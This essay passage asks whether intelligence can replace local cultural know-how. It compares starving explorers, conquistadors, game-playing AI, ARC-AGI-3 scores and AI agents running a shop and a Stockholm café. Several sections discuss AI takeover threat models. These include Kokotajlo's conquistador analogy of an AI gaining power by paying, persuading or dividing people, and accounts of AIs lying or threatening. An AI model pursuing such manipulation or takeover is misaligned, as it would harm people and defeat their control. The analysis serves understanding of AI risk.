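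Obvious failures would also protect people only if people acted on them. Scott Alexander and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this in an April 2025 interview with Patel about a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Patel thought that if many AI systems took part in a conspiracy, one of them would slip up and people would catch it. Kokotajlo also expected such warning signs, but he feared that rivals racing each other would apply a superficial fix and carry on. Alexander said that people would once have been alarmed by an AI that lied or made threats, but that when AIs did these things, people dismissed the behavior as a side effect of training.

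*Limits to Learning* argues that a single AI cannot threaten humanity's existence but that a group of them could. If people let AI systems run part of the economy, the systems could develop their own culture that people could not follow, and people might eventually be unable to manage without the systems. The essay therefore recommends institutions like the separation of powers, which keep any one group from gaining too much control, rather than a search for perfect values to give a machine.

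### Evidence about greater intelligence

Boyd and colleagues present the lost explorer cases as a natural experiment in which local know-how varied while intelligence stayed about the same. If that is right, the cases cannot show what would happen to someone with the explorers' ignorance and much greater intelligence, because no such person was there. In the same way, a farmer who waters one of two equally fertilised fields can learn what water does for the crop, but not what twice as much fertiliser would do.

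A defender of the argument could reply that some of the explorers' problems would have been hard for any mind. Someone much cleverer than Wills would have had to wait just as long to find out what a batch of nardoo did to him. But a better reasoner might have needed fewer tests, or avoided the problem. Wills's hosts ate fish as well as nardoo, and he knew by early May that they would feed him. Someone who saw sooner how much the explorers depended on their help might have kept Burke from quarrelling with them, and would then have had less need to find a safe recipe.

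The totem experiment does vary reasoning ability, by comparing ordinary people with random bots, and reasoning helped more when players could also copy. If that pattern continued above the human level, greater intelligence would be especially useful to an AI that had access to human culture. But the experiment didn't test reasoning above that level, and a further increase in intelligence might not bring a similar gain.

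In the April 2025 interview, Patel told Alexander that Europeans who starved where food was plentiful show how little intelligence helps people make sense of a new environment. Patel joked that this had made him wonder whether superhuman AI was "fake". Alexander answered that the comparison was unfair, because Aboriginal Australians had a head start of about 50,000 years. He thought a team of ethnobotanists, scientists who study how people use plants, could work out in much less time which Australian plants were safe.

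The ethnobotanists would probably succeed, but they are a poor example of what intelligence can do by itself. They need not be cleverer than Wills, because their advantage is inherited knowledge of chemistry, including vitamins and enzymes, just as the *Grafton* castaways inherited carpentry and smithing. Their success would show that general science can replace a good deal of local know-how. Fifty thousand years is also far longer than the time Burke's party had, which was about seven weeks.

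Alexander also expected a superhuman AI to learn more from each example, choose better experiments, think faster and divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies. Patel objected that people expect such a system to compress centuries of progress into a few years, and perhaps to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy. Alexander replied that the AI would still proceed by trial and error, but would do much more of it in simulations. He suggested that if engineers now learn half of what they need from simulation and half from tests, an AI might learn 90 percent from simulation. He gave progress as fast as in their scenario only about a 20 percent chance.

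Simulation works best where people already understand the causes. In 1861, nobody could have simulated nardoo's effects on the body, because nobody knew that thiamine existed. An AI that knew modern biochemistry could do much better, but that knowledge comes from cumulative culture.

Patel also imagined a superhuman AI in ancient Rome that knew nothing of later history. He thought it would do less for the Roman economy than ordinary people who knew about steam engines and railways. Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought the AI could have worked out from first principles that steam from burning fuel would eventually drive machines, and that it would need less practice than people to learn the same amount.

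Knowing that a machine is possible is only a small part of being able to build it, as Isaac Strain's men found when they tried to replace their fishhook. Kokotajlo's point about practice is more important, because people learn skills like these by practising. If an AI needed a tenth as many attempts as a person, it could master in a month what takes a person most of a year. Each attempt would still take time, and the AI could learn only a limited amount from an attempt that showed only success or failure. The explorers' deaths do not help estimate how few attempts an AI would need.

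### An AI that can read and ask

Current language models differ from Levy's machine, which has great intelligence but no culture. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains, developers train these models to predict the words in billions of human-written texts. The models therefore start with an enormous amount of inherited knowledge. *Limits to Learning* itself likens this training to the way people learn by imitation.

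Writers who accept that intelligence cannot replace cultural know-how still disagree about what this implies for AI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites Henrich to argue that a system which cannot inherit, reinterpret and extend earlier knowledge lacks part of the intelligence that characterises human civilisation. An AI might meet that requirement, and language models already meet part of it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares these models with earlier inventions for sharing knowledge, including Wikipedia, and presents this comparison as more useful than worrying about superintelligent agents. The comparison explains well where the models' abilities come from, but people also get most of their knowledge from others and can still use it to pursue their own aims.

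An AI that had read about Burke and Wills would know that nardoo contains thiaminase and would recommend eating other foods as well, which already makes it far better informed than Wills. But written accounts differ on whether people roasted, soaked or washed the spore cases, so the AI still could not be sure which step made the bread safer. It might ask someone who had learned the method from older relatives, if there were such a person.

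Burke's party could have asked too, but they could not make themselves understood. An AI would seldom have that difficulty, but the person it asked, like the Hadza bow makers, might know how to do something without being able to explain it fully. On Levy's view, an AI might need a body to learn such know-how, tracking for example.

An AI that asks people for their know-how also needs them to be willing to answer. Wills's hosts fed him for a while and then asked him to leave. An AI that people trusted could learn a great deal from them, but if they came to see it as an enemy, they might refuse or lie. The lost explorer argument would then apply to whatever the AI had not already learned.

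### Many copies, and Henrich's doubts

An AI system can be copied in full, without the years a human expert needs to teach a student. Many copies could run different trials at once and pool the results, like the hundred households in the recipe example. But copies that reason alike may all try the same things, as many of the lone players in the totem experiment did at first. Copies would also need separate materials for physical experiments, and could not make a thousand parallel attempts to take over the same world.

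Henrich raised similar doubts in his March 2025 interview with Patel, who had suggested that billions of AI systems might share knowledge directly and thereby far surpass human culture. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the "collective brain", his term for the problem-solving power of a connected population. But he pointed out that many innovations begin when someone makes a mistake in copying and the result is better than the original. He also argued that chance meetings matter, citing research in Silicon Valley which found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees use the same coffee shops.

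Henrich also worried that a population of AI systems would be too uniform. Economic crises, bad weather, wars and epidemics constantly disrupt human societies, and he thinks these shocks bring new information and new problems. When Patel imagined making a thousand exact copies of a successful company staffed by AI, Henrich replied that a culture that works well now might fail a decade later, after everything around it had changed. He accepted that keeping many different versions could solve this.

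He thinks some of the most important innovations were institutions that nobody designed for their eventual effects. He credits one branch of Christianity with turning European families into small monogamous households, which greatly changed how European societies worked. He was not sure an AI would have thought of that. But he told Patel he had no strong opinions about these questions, and in answering them he did not cite the explorers as a reason to expect AI to be weak. He was most interested in AI as a tool for human groups, since people have things they care about and want to invent.

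Henrich's point about errors identifies a real problem, but adding random variation to a computer program is easy, while recognising the rare mistake that helps is harder. The bots in the totem experiment produced plenty of variation and achieved little. When young Greenlanders mistakenly hung their kayak rudders too low, hunters could tell that the change helped because they felt the boat hold its course. Copies of an AI would need an equally good way to judge their mistakes. They often have one in software, where a program either passes a test or fails it, but judging a new institution could take decades.

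Several recent writers think progress in AI will come from groups of systems rather than one supreme mind. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model, as well as growing populations of agents that copy themselves and work together. Petter Holme, who studies social networks, wrote a friendly but sceptical reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). People in groups can reinforce each other's mistakes, as they did in the experiment with coloured plants.

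The economist Glen Weyl argues in Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that religions, governments and companies already display superintelligence, since they achieve things that no individual could. His example is kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which managers told factory workers selected facts about the whole production process so that the workers could improve their own part of it. If Weyl is right, people have lived with one kind of superhuman intelligence for a very long time. But these institutions are made up of people, who have to eat and sleep and may refuse to go along, and a company staffed by AI would have fewer such limits.

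### Camels, bodies and power stations

Henrich told Patel that the camels that escaped from an Australian expedition needed no culture because of their bodies. Cooking and soaking partly digest food for people, who are now worse than chimpanzees at detoxifying it. The explorers therefore died partly because they had human stomachs and skin. Software has neither, so it does not need to know how to prepare nardoo or sew a parka.

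The camels had a great advantage in bodies suited to the desert, but this did not make up for bad treatment. The last two that Burke, Wills and King had with them were exhausted from carrying loads across the continent and soon died, while the escaped camels could rest and graze.

An AI also depends on physical supplies. Its chips need electricity and cooling, which require power stations, mines, factories and repair crews. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* notes that a data centre's hardware and staff keep the AI running without any help from the AI itself. In this respect an AI resembles Franklin's crews while they still had a ship full of food, because it does not need to learn how to sustain itself as long as the supplies last. If it ever had to manage without people, it would need a great deal of practical know-how about machinery, much of which technicians have learned on the job.

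The same paper argues that AI will not want to dominate people, because natural selection never gave it a drive to compete for resources. This claim is about motives, while the lost explorer argument is about ability. An AI with no wish for power might still be able to take it if someone instructed it to.

A human brain cannot grow much larger in one lifetime, and what it has learned disappears when its owner dies unless other people have picked it up. Much of human culture exists to get around these limits. An AI can get more memory and pass on everything it knows to its successor, so it may need social learning less than people do. It would still need observations to learn anything that nobody had yet discovered. People could also reduce its lead by adopting some of its discoveries, whereas other apes could never learn to use most human inventions.

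### Conquistadors and their local allies

Some explorers starved among thriving local people, but Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, draws attention to outsiders who won. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Hernán Cortés invaded the Aztec empire in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in the 1530s. Each led a small force, and Cortés ruled Mexico two years after arriving, though he had known very little about it when he landed.

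In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wanted to correct the idea that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. He described military takeover as largely a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. By his account, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. Spanish weapons were better but far from invincible. The guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

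Disease is an obvious alternative explanation for the conquests in the Americas, where smallpox and other European infections killed enormous numbers of people. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He also pointed out that disease did not help Afonso, who fought people already exposed to the same infections. This is a good argument against the disease explanation for the Indian Ocean, but a weaker one for Mexico and Peru.

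Kokotajlo's examples also suffer from selection bias. He began with two of the most extreme successes, then looked for a third and found it in about twenty minutes. When someone asked about failures, he estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. The conquerors and the lost explorers were therefore much the same sort of people, and their fates depended heavily on what they found when they arrived.

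Cortés found an empire in which farmers grew a surplus of food and officials collected it as tribute. He could live off that maize without learning to grow it if he won over or defeated the people who controlled the farmers, and the Spanish at first left many local rulers and tribute systems in place. The Netsilik had little food to spare and no ruler who could have ordered them to feed 105 sailors. Burke tried force at Cooper Creek, but the Yandruwandha could move camp, and three weak men could not stop them. In a place with stores of food, tax collectors and people who cannot easily leave, conquest may be easier than survival.

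The conquerors also got quicker feedback from politics than Wills got from eating nardoo. An ambassador who makes an offer may learn within a day whether it has failed. Many of the Aztecs' neighbours also had a reason to help the conquerors, because they wanted the Aztecs defeated. An outsider's knowledge of ambition, fear and rivalry is more likely to be useful in a new country than his knowledge of plants.

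An AI that worked through people would be in a position more like Cortés's than Franklin's. Billions of people already know how to grow food, run power stations and make weapons, and the AI could pay them, persuade them or set them against each other without needing to learn their skills. The lost explorer argument is therefore a poor reason to dismiss this kind of takeover, though it is a better reason to doubt that an AI could quickly manage without people afterwards.

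The conquistadors are much weaker evidence that intelligence alone would be enough. They brought ships, steel and horses that many generations had developed. Kokotajlo attributes their skill at diplomacy mainly to experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. Levy and *Limits to Learning* deny this, and Cortés's success cannot settle the dispute because he had relevant experience. Kokotajlo says his cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

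## AI systems that learn without human knowledge, and AI systems that lack local knowledge

Comparisons between AI and the lost explorers often merge two situations. In one, a system has no human knowledge of its task, like the intelligent machine without culture that Levy imagines. In the other, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing but has no information about the place where it has to act. Franklin's officers were closer to the second situation, since they had an extensive library and a crew that included engineers and former whalers. Some computer programs have almost no human knowledge, but every explorer has had some, since even a castaway brings skills from home.

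### Learning Go and Minecraft from scratch

Strategy in the board game Go is cumulative culture, because players have refined and taught it for centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned largely from millions of moves by human experts before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

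AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The program used these estimates to look several moves ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone. It then adjusted the network to better predict the moves it had chosen and the winner of each game, so it played slightly better in each round of games. After three days, it beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion by 100 games to none. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it also developed new strategies.

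This result contradicts any general claim that a single learner cannot match what a culture has built up over centuries. But AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than any person could get. Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that it played 4.9 million games in three days of training, or about 19 games a second. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The explorers could not have practiced on that scale as a substitute for learning from teachers.

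A program can also use the rules of Go to look ahead and work out exactly what position each move will produce. Nobody had such rules for Cooper Creek, so a closer comparison is DreamerV3, a program that had to learn how the world of the video game Minecraft works.

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player normally has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch", without learning from human players. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and learns which actions to take largely from those predictions. Its designers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks rather than tuning it for Minecraft.

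*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which went back to human experience and learned from recordings of contractors playing Minecraft. In its tests, a series of prompts also guided the agents through the intermediate steps towards a diamond, so people supplied the order of the steps too. Even when an agent can easily practise on its own, watching people who already know what to do is a useful shortcut.

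AlphaGo Zero and DreamerV3 could fail as many times as learning required. A lost game used a little electricity, the next could start at once, and the program received a definite signal of whether it had won or found a diamond. Burke, Wills and King had none of these advantages when they tried to live on nardoo.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

AlphaGo Zero shows what a machine can learn with almost unlimited practice, but the explorers had to learn from very little. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to the explorers' problem because it tests how efficiently AI systems learn in environments they have never seen.

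Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and even conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing video games. Players need only basic ideas that people acquire early, for example that objects persist and can collide. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

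ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calculates an AI's score on each level by dividing the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Blind trial and error therefore lowers the score sharply, while time spent thinking does not affect it.

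The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means some people solved each one, not that an ordinary person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among people who completed it. This is a fairly demanding standard because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

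When the benchmark came out, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent. By November, the best models were close to the maximum score, according to ARC Prize's published results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
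| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

These models succeeded without making more attempts than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

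Memory greatly affected Astra's score. It scored at most 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Wills kept a journal for similar reasons, though nobody knows how much more he would have learned if he had perfectly remembered everything he ate.

Astra used inherited knowledge to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, so they did not test intelligence without culture. It recorded the games in a compact notation resembling algebra and, when it could run code, wrote programs to search mazes and check its predictions against what happened. It used mathematics and programming much as the *Grafton* castaways used carpentry and smithing. The scores are good evidence that a system with enough general knowledge can work out some unfamiliar places without local teachers.

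The models may also have been more familiar with such places than they seem. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour in those puzzles without being told the numbering. If developers have since trained their models on games resembling ARC-AGI-3, the models are less like Franklin's sailors than like the Inuit who moved east from Alaska, who were experts in one part of the Arctic and adapted to another. The foundation keeps most of the games private and made them different from the public ones, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

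In an earlier result, local know-how helped a weaker model, but only where it applied. People who had studied a few of the public games wrote strategies and tools to help models play. With this help, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and receive exact feedback. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 fit both conditions, because the models had read a vast amount of mathematics and checking a proof is easy compared with finding one. The proofs are strong evidence of what reasoning can add to inherited knowledge, but they do not test reasoning without that knowledge.

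### Shops and a café

Learning to run a business is harder than learning to play a game, because customers have their own aims and a bad decision may not affect the accounts for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers by text message. It could search the web and keep notes, and Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

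The shop lost money, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes few errors that came simply from a lack of local knowledge. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them for less than they cost. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It might not have discovered this alone, but it kept the price even after an employee told it. Another employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end its discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

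Much less advice than this agent received would have helped the explorers. The agent did not reliably correct its mistakes even after its customers explained them in plain English.

The second phase went much better, and weeks that made a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and could see what it had paid for each item, track its customers, and compare suppliers with a web browser. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic compares such procedures to the "institutional memory" that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Through them, people gave the agent a little of what other shopkeepers already knew.

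Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The customers were also getting tired of asking for discounts. A second AI agent, which acted as the shopkeeper's manager, cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots.

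Some errors remained that better local knowledge would not have prevented. The agents nearly agreed to sell onions months ahead at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids, and the shopkeeper offered someone a wage below California's legal minimum. The agents could have looked up both rules, which are public, but nothing had prompted them to. Anthropic attributes many of the other problems to the models' training to be helpful, which made them behave more like a friend than a business owner.

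Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco with $100,000, a three-year lease and an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance rules it had written.

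An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and its mistakes are the clearest examples of missing local knowledge. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also applied to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) adds that Mona arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code.

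A person who had spent a morning in the café would probably have avoided all of these mistakes. They were also easy to fix, because the baristas knew the café and worked for Mona. An agent with such staff can ask them for local know-how instead of discovering it by itself, but it has to recognize when to ask.

Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days ordered too much bread or none. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed these mistakes on the model's limited memory. Once earlier orders dropped out of the text the model could take in at one time, it had no record of them. After Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with GPT-5.5, a barista noticed that Mona checked the stock down to the last box. But when a reporter visited in June, most of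 the menu was unavailable, and the café had lost 93.8 percent of its starting money.

The Stockholm café run by Mona, an AI, still had not made a profit in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. No human manager ran an identical café for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to Mona. Setting up a café is expensive, and a good manager might also have lost money there.

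The models in these trials are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. GPT-5.5, which ran the café in June, scored only 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A model that can work out almost any of the games in that test might manage a café much better, or the games might be poor preparation for dealing with customers and suppliers.

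### Places where results come slowly

AlphaGo Zero's method would be impractical where each attempt takes a week, since 4.9 million attempts made one after another would take about 94,000 years. DreamerV3's approach is more promising because its world model's predictions can replace some real attempts. But a world model can predict only the kinds of effects that appear in its observations. If it learned only from the first few nardoo meals at Cooper Creek, it would predict that men who eat their fill of nardoo stay healthy.

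ARC-AGI-3 shows that leading models can learn from few attempts when they see the result of each one immediately. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the first level is an easy tutorial. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A game closer to the nardoo problem would have no undo key and would include a food that harmed the player hundreds of turns later, and only if the player had eaten little else. The current scores don't show how well a model would do at such a game, though the effect of memory on Astra's results suggests that the model would need to keep good records.

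Feedback from the café is slow and noisy. Suppose it makes ten sales a day on average, and a better menu would raise that to eleven. Sales would vary by about three from day to day even if nothing changed. The manager would need about 12 weeks with each menu before the expected difference in average daily sales was twice its usual chance variation. Greater intelligence cannot make customers arrive faster, but the manager could ask them what they want or find out what sells in other cafés. A company with 168 similar cafés could try each menu in half of them and have as much evidence after one day.

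People also react to the manager in ways that a game does not. The office customers talked Claude into discounts and free items, so pleasing them cost the shop money. People also stocked the shelves and made the coffee, so even an agent that ran all of these businesses perfectly would not have shown that it could learn a physical skill such as hunting seals.
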